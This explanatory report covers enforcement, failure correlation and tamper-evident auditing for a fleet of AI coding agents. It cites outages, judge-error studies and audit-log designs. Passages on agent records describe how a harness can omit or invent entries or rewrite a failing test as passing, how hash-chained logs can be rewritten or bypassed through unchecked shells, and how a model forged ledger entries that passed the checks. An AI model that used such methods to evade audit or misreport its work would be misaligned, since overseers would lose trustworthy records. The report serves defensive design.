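Research in 2025 and 2026 weakened the case for relying on secure hardware that an attacker physically possesses. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of recent servers. They used it to extract attestation keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections, according to Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*. This is worse for enforcement than a leak of ordinary data, because someone with such a key could sign evidence that a machine is running software that it isn't. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* reported another physical attack on both companies' protections.

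Intel replied to TEE.fail by repeating that its products were never meant to resist such physical attacks (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD said the same of its own products and added that it plans no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). AMD also gave this answer to a separate group of European researchers in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects this defence. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors published their limits, so they have a point about what they promised. But customers often buy this protection so that they don't have to trust a cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to every server. For those customers, Schneier's objection seems right.

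In November 2026 AMD announced versions of its Versal chips designed to resist physical tampering, as TechPowerUp reported in *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Versal chips go into embedded devices, so they might suit a robot or drone that strangers can pick up, but they don't protect the server processors that TEE.fail affected.

For the coding fleet, the company should assume that a thief with enough time can defeat the enforcement on a stolen laptop. The company can limit the damage by giving each laptop its own keys and revoking them as soon as someone reports the theft. Actions that would be especially harmful if a thief took them, such as large payments, also need a check on a server that the thief doesn't have.

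## When one error reaches the whole fleet

A mistake in the company's own rules can reach all 10,000 agents without an attack. A fault in anything every laptop shares, such as the rules or the enforcement software, can take out the whole fleet even when each device enforces policy itself. The argument that local enforcement makes devices fail separately holds only for faults confined to one device, such as a broken disk.

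### The average loss hides the worst case

Suppose the company uses a central policy server, with a 1% chance each year of a failure that disables all 10,000 agents. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 agents a year, but in any given year the company loses either none or all of them.

Now suppose each laptop makes its own decisions, and its enforcement software has a 1% chance per year of failing and disabling the agent, independently of the other laptops. The expected loss is still 100, but the standard deviation is only

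√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

The company would lose between 80 and 120 agents in about 19 years out of 20, and the chance of losing all 10,000 is practically zero.

In a third case, a tenth of each laptop's 1% risk comes from causes that hit every laptop at once. Each year there is a 0.1% chance of losing the whole fleet, and otherwise each laptop fails independently with a probability of 0.9%. The expected loss is almost unchanged at 99.9 agents, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to 313.

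The third case uses the beta-factor model, which safety engineers apply to groups of backup components. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. It splits each component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common part:

λ = λ<sub>ind</sub> + λ<sub>ccf</sub>,  β = λ<sub>ccf</sub> / λ

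β is the share of failures that come from common causes, so β = 0.1 in the third case. The table shows other values of β for the same fleet, with each laptop's total risk at about 1%.

| Common share (β) | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Yearly chance of losing all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 100 | 313 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 100 | 702 | 0.5% |
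| 100% | 100 | 995 | 1% |

The company could learn very little from its past losses about which row it is in. With β at 10%, there is a 99% chance of no common-cause failure in ten years, and until one happens the records look just like those of a fleet with independent failures.

The model is crude because in it a common cause disables either everything or nothing. Real common causes often hit only part of a fleet, such as the machines that run one operating system.

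### Why identical copies fail together

According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a paper on digital controls in nuclear plants, a common-cause failure needs a cause and a coupling factor, which is the condition that lets one cause affect many components. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because the same causes are likely to make them fail. The coding agents are alike in all four ways: they do the same job, run the same vendor's software, get updates from the same staff and work on the same network.

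Well-designed backup equipment typically has a β of 1% to 10%, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* says that sharing an environment, design or maintenance raises it. The paper uses 20% for poorly separated components and 50% for a stressed scenario. A fleet of identical copies probably belongs near the top of that range or above it, though these figures were not measured on software agents.

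Whether copies of the same software fail together depends mostly on whether the trigger reaches them all at once. Every copy of the hook that Shaw tested would mishandle a very large integer, but each agent would propose one at a different time, if ever, so the failures would look independent. A new rule that crashes the hook, however, would reach every laptop in the same hour.

A flaw shared by a whole fleet can stay hidden for a long time if the conditions that trigger it are scattered. In June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The cars met those closures one at a time, so a flaw in thousands of vehicles first appeared as a few separate incidents.

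### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The best-known failure of this kind involved CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program that enforces its rules locally. The sensor runs on each customer's machine, looks for signs of an attack and can block it. It makes these decisions itself, using detection rules that CrowdStrike sends from the cloud.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor with a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this did no harm for months because the tests and the first rules of this type all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never had to read that field. CrowdStrike released four such rules in March and April, and they worked as intended.

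On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic validator passed both, because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. When a sensor applied the rule for the 21st field, it tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a cycle of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but a machine that keeps crashing cannot easily download a correction. It took until 29 July to bring about 99% of the Windows sensors back online.

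Each sensor made its decisions locally, but the failures were not independent because one central update triggered the same flaw in every sensor that received it. Machines were unaffected if they differed from the rest by running Mac or Linux, having an older sensor, or being offline during those 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike already released its software in stages. New versions of the sensor went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it treated detection rules as configuration data, not code, and sent them to everyone at once, with no way for customers to delay them.

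### Google Cloud's blank fields

Google made almost the same distinction between code and data a year later. Each region of Google Cloud runs its own copy of a program called Service Control, which checks whether incoming requests comply with policies and usage quotas. Each copy reads policies from a database in its region, so these decisions are local too.

On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The release showed no problems because no existing policy made the new code run. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone entered a policy change with unintended blank fields. The databases copied it worldwide within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, ran the untested code, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

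Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report. Google's engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had a "red button" to switch it off, and the engineers had switched it off everywhere within 40 minutes. Congdon's *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (2025) lists Cloudflare, OpenAI, Anthropic and Replit among the services that went down in the outage.

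The largest regions took longer to recover because restarting the service caused a new overload. When the copies of Service Control restarted in us-central-1, they all read from the same database and overloaded it, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The usual remedy, which Google had not put in place, is for each program to wait a random time before retrying, and to wait longer after each failure. In the coding fleet, 10,000 laptops polling hourly produce about three requests a second. If they all restarted and requested their rules within ten seconds, the controller would get 1,000 requests a second. Spreading those requests over ten minutes would reduce the rate to about 17 a second.

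Google promised to copy such data in stages, leaving time to detect problems, and to make Service Control fail open. Failing open is reasonable for a quota, since the worst result is usually that some customers exceed their limits for an hour. It would be a poor choice for a rule against sending out access keys, because one faulty policy record could then remove the rule from every agent at once. A company should therefore decide separately for each rule whether it fails open or closed.

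A smaller outage in 2026 affected agents more directly. On 27 February, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models share, and customers' requests failed more often for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud's status page. The outage also affected Dialogflow CX and Agent Assist, two customer service products that depend on Gemini. An agent that could switch from one Gemini model to another had no real backup, since both models relied on the same filter. Google's automated monitoring took 17 minutes to raise an alert, and engineers then reversed the change.

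### When every vehicle asks for help at once

A common cause can also come from outside the system, without a bad update. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote service to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped mid-street with their hazard lights flashing.

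Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in batches. A comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is hard to do if the remote service handles each car separately.

Fleets of software agents have the same weakness if they refer uncertain actions to people. The 10,000 coding agents propose 1,000 actions a second. If one action in 10,000 needs a person's approval, reviewers get six requests a minute. Five reviewers who each spend 30 seconds on a request can answer ten. Suppose a popular code library then changes its licence, and one action in 1,000 becomes uncertain. The reviewers now get 60 requests a minute and can still answer only ten. After an hour, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait five hours for review.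 Nobody could have predicted this from the average workload, because the requests are not independent.

Waymo's solution was to send every car information about regional power cuts so that it could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should prevent another backlog, but if the new behaviour is wrong in some situation, every car will make the same mistake.

A larger failure followed in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters in The Express Tribune (2026). Nobody was hurt, although other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two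 hours, including time stopped on an elevated ring road.

The cause is less certain than in the American cases. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese report from 100 days later, also attributes the stoppage to a lost connection, which it says triggered each car's rule to stop where it was. Baidu had still not published the cause in early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

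If that account is right, every car failed closed, as its designers intended. Stopping may be sensible for one car that loses its connection, but 100 cars stopping at once on main roads is a hazard. A draft Chinese standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle a lost connection with their onboard systems instead of relying on remote help. Zhu suggested that the cars pull over to the roadside.

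After the outage, China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences to all companies, even though Baidu's rivals were operating normally, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, April 2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that authorisations had resumed by late July.

Sometimes the shared cause is just traffic. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) describes Waymo cars that idled in the same holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked the road for hours.

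### Releasing rules in stages

CrowdStrike and Google both tested new code on part of their systems first, but sent the data that triggered the fault to everyone at once. An agent's policy is the same kind of data, so it needs a staged release too. CrowdStrike now sends new detection rules to a small "canary" group and then to successively larger groups, or rings. After each step, it collects reports from the machines before continuing, and it withdraws the rules if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules.

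For the coding fleet, the company could send a new policy to 100 laptops, wait an hour, send it to 900 more, wait another four hours, and send it to the remaining 9,000. A rule that crashed every laptop it reached would then disable 100 agents instead of 10,000.

Small groups are much less likely to reveal rare faults. If a rule breaks one laptop in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure among the first 100 laptops is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or 9.5%. Among the first 1,000, it is 63%. The groups also have to resemble the rest of the fleet. If all 100 canary laptops are Macs, they can't reveal a fault that affects only Windows.

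Staging is also poor at catching a rule that accidentally permits too much. Developers see fewer refusals, so the canary group may look healthier than before. As with a deleted guardrail pattern, the company needs to run test attacks to notice the error.

The main drawback is delay. In this plan, 900 laptops wait one hour and 9,000 wait five, for a total of 45,900 agent-hours under the old rules. The agents propose about 16.5 million actions in that time. If one in a million breaks the new rule, about 17 violations go through, compared with about two from hourly polling alone. That is tolerable for routine changes, but not for a rule that has to stop an attack in progress.

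For urgent rules, a short first stage is a better compromise than skipping the stages. CrowdStrike's faulty update shows the danger of skipping them, since it belonged to a system designed to respond quickly to new threats. If 100 laptops run an urgent rule for five minutes before the rest of the fleet gets it, they propose 3,000 actions, which should be enough to reveal a rule that crashes the software or blocks nearly everything.

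A staged rollout also leaves different laptops under different rules for a while. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks whether Google's plan to copy data in steps might itself cause a future outage by leaving regions with inconsistent data. In the coding fleet, an agent under the new policy might hand a file to an agent under the old one, which could upload it to a site the new policy forbids. A company can reduce this problem by putting agents that work together in the same ring.

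### Going back to the last good rules

Rollback means returning to the previous version when a new one causes trouble. The controller can compare laptops that have the new rules with laptops that don't, and reverse the change when crashes or refusals rise above a limit. This is usually faster than waiting for a person to decide, but if the limit is too low, an ordinary busy morning could trigger the rollback of a good rule.

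Central rollback fails when devices cannot receive it, as happened to many CrowdStrike customers. Each laptop should therefore keep its last-known-good rules, the most recent version that ran without trouble for, say, a day. If the enforcement software crashes twice soon after an update, it should reload that version and report the problem. The recovery code has to run before the new rules load, because otherwise a fault that crashes the operating system would stop the recovery code too.

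Rolling back also restores any problem the new rules were meant to fix, such as a data leak, and someone who can crash the enforcement software could trigger a rollback on purpose to reopen the leak. The company can mark a few updates as irreversible, so that an agent stops if it cannot apply them. Rollback also conflicts with protections against replaying old policies, because these make a device reject any version older than its current one. For a central rollback, the controller can avoid this conflict by sending the old rules under a new, signed version number.

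A rollback can unblock agents that a faulty rule stopped, but it can't retrieve e-mails that the faulty rule let them send.

### Using different engines

Because identical software can fail everywhere at once, a company could run one engine on half of its laptops and a different engine on the rest. Suppose each engine has an independent 0.1% chance per year of a fault that disables every laptop running it. The expected loss from such faults stays at ten agents a year, but the chance of losing all 10,000 agents falls from 0.1% to one in a million, while the chance of losing 5,000 is about 0.2%. The drawback is that the two engines may interpret a rule differently, so that an action allowed on one laptop is blocked on another.

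The company could instead run both engines on every laptop and require both to approve each action, much as Oathpost does. This protects against wrong approvals. If each engine had a 1% chance of wrongly approving a particular harmful action and the errors were independent, both would do so 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each engine's errors were common to both, the figure would be about 0.11%, so the second engine would reduce the risk by a factor of nine instead of 100. Adding more engines that shared these errors could not bring it below 0.1%. Outages also become more likely, because a crash in either engine stops the agent.

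Engines written by separate teams can still share an error if both teams work from the same ambiguous rule or rely on the same library. CrowdStrike's validator and sensor were separate programs, but the validator's developers used the wrong definition of what the sensor would receive.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Many designs use language models to judge actions that fixed rules cannot handle. Recent studies have found that different models' errors overlap heavily, so asking several models and counting their votes provides less diversity than it seems to.

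Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A correlation of 0 would mean that one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 would mean that the two always fail together. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

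where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because n<sub>eff</sub> can never exceed 1/ρ. With this correlation, even 1,000 judges would be worth fewer than five.

Using better models doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence between the errors of the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. One likely reason is that good models make few mistakes on easy cases, so their remaining errors are mostly on hard cases that all of them tend to get wrong.

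*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.391, which makes nine judges worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If those items were harmful actions that every judge approved, even a rule that let any single judge block an action would have let all 51 through. About half of the shared errors came from the judges' bias toward the label "contradiction".

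Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are specialised products for scoring text against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they could spend more effort on each answer. The paper tested only two decision models and could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training and criteria that leave important conventions unstated. Unclear criteria would be a problem for any judge, so a company should probably clarify its rules before it pays for a second model.

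The judge's errors may also match those of the agent it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and that this is especially common for models from the same company or family. A coding agent might miss the secrets in a file and propose to upload it, and a judge built on a related model might miss them too and approve the upload. If all 10,000 laptops use that judge, it can approve the same mistake on every one.

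These studies mostly had models grade text, so the numbers may differ for agents' actions. A company can measure how often its own judges all miss the same violation by collecting a few hundred actions that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, running every judge on them, and counting the forbidden actions that all the judges approve. Hossain and colleagues recommend also using trusted examples like these to choose a voting method. For the actions that every judge gets wrong, the company needs a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule that searches each upload for the exact text of the company's access keys.

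## Keeping a record that outsiders can check

After a leak or an outage, someone has to establish what the agents did, and that person may not trust the company that ran them. Suppose a customer finds its data on a public file-sharing site and suspects one of the 10,000 coding agents. The company replies that its policy forbids such uploads and that its log contains none. An auditor who wants to check this reply has five questions:

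1. Which rules applied to the agent at the time?
2. What did the agent propose to do?
3. What did the decision point decide, and did a person approve it?
4. What happened next?
5. Is any action missing from the record?

A reader can answer the first four questions from a good log entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that stores the proposed tool call, the policy version and verdict, any human approval, the command that ran and its result. The recorder also stores what the agent had read, which software the agent was running and who delegated the task. Oathpost's record lists only decisions, so a reader can't use it to answer the fourth question.

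Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only that one.

No field can answer the fifth question, because an action that nobody recorded has no entry.

### Who keeps the record

If the controller keeps the record, an auditor can search the whole fleet's entries in one place, which is the appeal of the single record in Tallam's design. But whoever runs the controller can alter that record, including the entries about their own conduct. An administrator could lift the ban on uploads for an hour, restore it, and delete both changes from the log.

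A laptop has evidence that the server may never receive, such as whether an approved upload ran. That evidence is easier to lose or alter than the server's records, because a thief can take the laptop, an attacker can wipe it, and the developer or the agent may be able to edit its files.

The software that runs the agent usually writes the device's record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept only a log that the harness wrote.

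Records can have gaps even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model to send one, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, and the saved records still looked complete.

Copying such records to a central server doesn't fill the gaps, because the central log still covers only actions that passed through an enforcement point. If an agent writes a file through an unchecked command shell, it makes no request, so there is no decision or log entry, and the other entries remain consistent with one another. The same limit applies to Shaw's evidence check, which compares the request a caller made with the one the decision service received.

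### A chain of three entries

Most recent designs for agent records use a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes this as a standard format in a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body. The draft is one person's proposal, and the IETF hasn't adopted it. Its rule is

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N − 1))

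where SHA-256 is a common hash function, and the software first puts each record into a standard form so that the same content always gives the same hash. Here is a chain with made-up three-character hashes (real ones have 64 characters):

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent read the crash log | None | 3f7 |
| 2 | Agent uploaded the crash log to a public site | 3f7 | a92 |
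| 3 | Agent closed the task | a92 | 5c4 |

If someone changes "public site" to "company server" in entry 2, its hash changes to, say, e18. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, a92, so the auditor finds a break. Deleting entry 2 also leaves a break, because entry 3 contains a92 and the entry now before it has the hash 3f7. Swapping entries 2 and 3 breaks the chain too.

Deleting entry 3 leaves no break, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening agents that work on genomes, points out that this is true of any chain cut short at the end. Changing the last entry is just as hard to detect, because no later entry contains its hash. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, the chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion at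 the very end.

The company that keeps the log can also rewrite the chain. After changing entry 2, it puts e18 into entry 3 and recalculates entry 3's hash, and the new chain passes every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took about 48 microseconds per entry. At that speed, the company could rewrite the fleet's 28.8 million entries for a day in about 23 minutes. Signing the entries prevents this only if someone other than the company holds the key. In Sharif's draft, signatures are optional and use the agent's own key.

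The easiest way to hide the upload is never to record it. Entry 3 then contains 3f7, and the chain is valid from the start. Dai and colleagues tested this by altering a coding harness so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Sequence numbers reveal when entries go missing on the way to the server. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, numbers every entry, and its checker reports missing numbers separately from altered entries. If a laptop numbers its own entries and the server receives 41, 42 and 44, the auditor knows to ask for 43. But an action that bypassed the enforcement point never got a number, so it leaves no gap, and someone who can rewrite the whole log can renumber it to hide a deletion.

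### Checkpoints and public logs

To prevent a rewrite, someone outside the company has to hold a checkpoint, which is a signed note of the log's entry count and latest hash. For the chain above, it would be "3 entries, ending in 5c4". If the company later rewrites entry 2, the final hash no longer matches, and if it deletes entry 3, the count is wrong. The outsider doesn't need to see the log's content. Storing the checkpoint in another of the company's own databases adds little because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, auditors would still have to trust the operator.

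The company can still rewrite anything it has recorded since the last checkpoint. At 1,000 actions a second, that is up to 3.6 million entries with hourly checkpoints, or 60,000 with checkpoints every minute.

Frequent checkpoints cost little to publish. Bindschaedler and colleagues published theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They measured the computation on a test network and projected a price of $2.30 for 1,000 checkpoints on a low-cost chain. At that price, one checkpoint a minute for an eight-hour day would cost the coding fleet about $1.10. Recording the entries would use about 5% of one processor's time, plus some for sealing each batch. At 512 bytes each, the entries would fill 15 GB a day. These figures come mostly from synthetic events, and real entries with long prompts or files would be bigger.

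A public append-only log lets more people check the record. The model is Certificate Transparency, which helps detect when an authority has issued a web certificate to an impostor, for example one posing as a bank. Major browsers reject a new certificate unless it comes with signed evidence that public logs have accepted it, and the bank can search those logs for certificates it never requested.

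The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. To prove that one entry is in the tree, the log supplies only the neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the root. In a log of 28.8 million entries, the proof takes 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. The log can also prove that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's.

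A dishonest log operator could still show the auditor one version of the log and the customer another, each internally consistent. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, neither the chain nor the tree revealed any of ten such forks, but comparing the versions with a published checkpoint revealed all ten. Outsiders therefore have to compare the checkpoints they receive with one another.

Certificate Transparency depends on browsers that refuse unlogged certificates and site owners who have a reason to check the logs. Some of this could carry over to agents. For example, a bank could refuse a payment if the agent had no receipt from a log. But when an agent deletes a file on a laptop, no outside party can refuse. A company's log is also mostly private, so the public version would contain only hashes, and nobody could recognise a bad entry by reading it.

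A public log seems better suited to facts about the agents themselves. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes a log of when agents are created, changed and revoked. The platform that governs the agents signs each entry, so an agent can't forge its own history, though the platform could still forge it. The draft leaves the roles of outside witnesses and monitors to a later version.

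Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worth the overhead mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. They didn't measure the alternatives, but their view seems right. For the coding fleet, sending a checkpoint every minute to an outside auditor and a few large customers would probably be enough.

### Finding actions that nobody recorded

Checkpoints protect only what is in the log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an agent's own records can never establish that they are complete. An agent that sends two authorised e-mails can produce the same log, signatures and checkpoints as one that also sends an unauthorised e-mail and leaves it out of the log. No method that reads only these records can distinguish the two cases.

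The auditor therefore needs a record that someone else wrote. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm says a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. The first step is to make the claim precise: in March, a person approved each external e-mail with an attachment before the agent sent it, and the approval named the recipient and the file. The auditor then compares the agent's log with the logs of the authorisation server, which issues approvals, and the mail gateway, which delivers the e-mail.

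| What the auditor finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree, and the approval came first | This e-mail followed the policy |
| The user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | This e-mail broke the policy, so the firm's claim is false |
| The agent's log names no approval, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecided |
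| The gateway delivered four e-mails, the agent's log lists three, and people also use the agent's account | Undecided until another record identifies the sender |

One violation would disprove the claim, but confirming it means accounting for every e-mail in March. The company could make its fleet easier to audit by giving each agent a separate account and using the same identifier for an action in every system it reaches. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), also a draft, would link records across systems in a similar way, from the user's request through any delegation to the final action.

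The model provider can also supply an independent record, since an agent that uses a cloud model has to contact the provider for every step. Dai and colleagues tested the use of an independent record by comparing the harness's record with a ledger kept outside the harness. The ledger listed all messages to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. Ledger entries missing from the harness's record were omissions, and anything found only in the harness's record was an invention or an alteration.

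With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, but found real gaps in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent's refused replies. People and language models given only the record did much worse. On a different set of records, the most accurate model flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the originals, and a majority vote of three people flagged 37% of the altered ones and 10% of the originals.

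The company could also falsify the ledger, but it cannot alter the provider's copies of the model calls. In this test, the copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly.

Recording only the model's messages is not enough. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing software test result to a passing one before either the model or the record received it, so the messages and the record contained the same false result. The ledger exposed all 11 cases because it showed that the test process had ended with an error code.

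Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the checking rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. It succeeded 35 times by reusing genuine sentences from the record. After a one-line fix, all 50 further attempts failed. The ledger had to hold slightly more data than the records it checked, and the researchers' stored version took up 2.78 times as much space as those records. The runs lasted at most seven minutes and involved only coding, so a fleet that works all day across many services would be harder to cover.

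An attested gateway would make it harder for agents to bypass the record, but it wouldn't make the record complete. More frequent audits are not a substitute for independent records. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which raising the chance of an audit deters some violations but leads to better concealment of the rest. This prediction is theoretical, but it suggests that a company should secure independent records before it pays for more audits.

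### Agents' records are also records of people

In the coding fleet, each laptop adds 2,880 entries a day to the log. Together they show when a developer started work, took a break and got stuck, and the full content may include private messages, passwords and customer data. The company has several ways to limit this:

| What the company stores centrally | What an auditor can check | Main drawback |
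|---|---|---|
| Full content | Everything recorded | Administrators and thieves can read it all |
| Metadata only, such as the time, tool and verdict | Which rules applied and what the decision point decided | Often too little to judge an action, but still reveals working habits |
| Hashes, with the content on the laptops | Whether a laptop has supplied the original content | The laptop may be lost, or its user may refuse |
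| Encrypted content, with a key for each entry | The entries whose keys the company discloses | Someone with the higher-level keys can read the rest |

Metadata can leave out what the auditor needs. Zhao notes that one IETF draft on agent identity requires logs to include the requested action but not its arguments, so a log could record that an agent sent an e-mail but not to whom.

Sharif's draft replaces the arguments of a tool call with their hash, but a thief can recover the hidden text by guessing if it has few possible values. If the text is only a salary in whole dollars below one million, the thief can hash every possible salary in about a second and find the match. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

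Bindschaedler and colleagues use selective disclosure. A master key generates a key for each batch of entries, and each batch key generates a key for each entry in the batch. An auditor investigating three entries gets three keys, decrypts those entries, and checks them against the hashes in the log. The auditor should choose the entries, because otherwise the company could disclose only harmless ones.

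This works only while the company controls the higher-level keys. If a court orders it to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read the whole batch. A one-minute batch contains 60,000 entries from across the fleet. Batches of 100 entries would expose far fewer, but publishing a checkpoint for each batch would cost about $660 a day instead of $1.10. The company could avoid this trade-off by generating keys separately for each laptop.

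Old content can be deleted without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the hashes and decisions, so the chain still passes verification. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, deleting an entry's key isn't enough to erase the content, because the batch key can regenerate that key.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires records only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. An agent that edits code would not normally qualify, but one that ranks job applicants usually would. If the company used AI to rate its developers from the agents' logs, the rating system could also be high-risk.

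| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever builds the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months; employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work |

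Article 19, as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* both set a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which data protection law can change.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Some documents, including the March version of Sharif's draft, still give the old date of August 2026.

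The law requires much less than an outside auditor would want. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require a hash chain, an outside checkpoint or any evidence of completeness, so a company could comply with a log that only it can check. Technical standards may add detail. Zhao reports that, as of September 2026, an international standard for AI logging (ISO/IEC 24970) was at the final-draft stage and a European one (prEN 18229-1) was awaiting approval.

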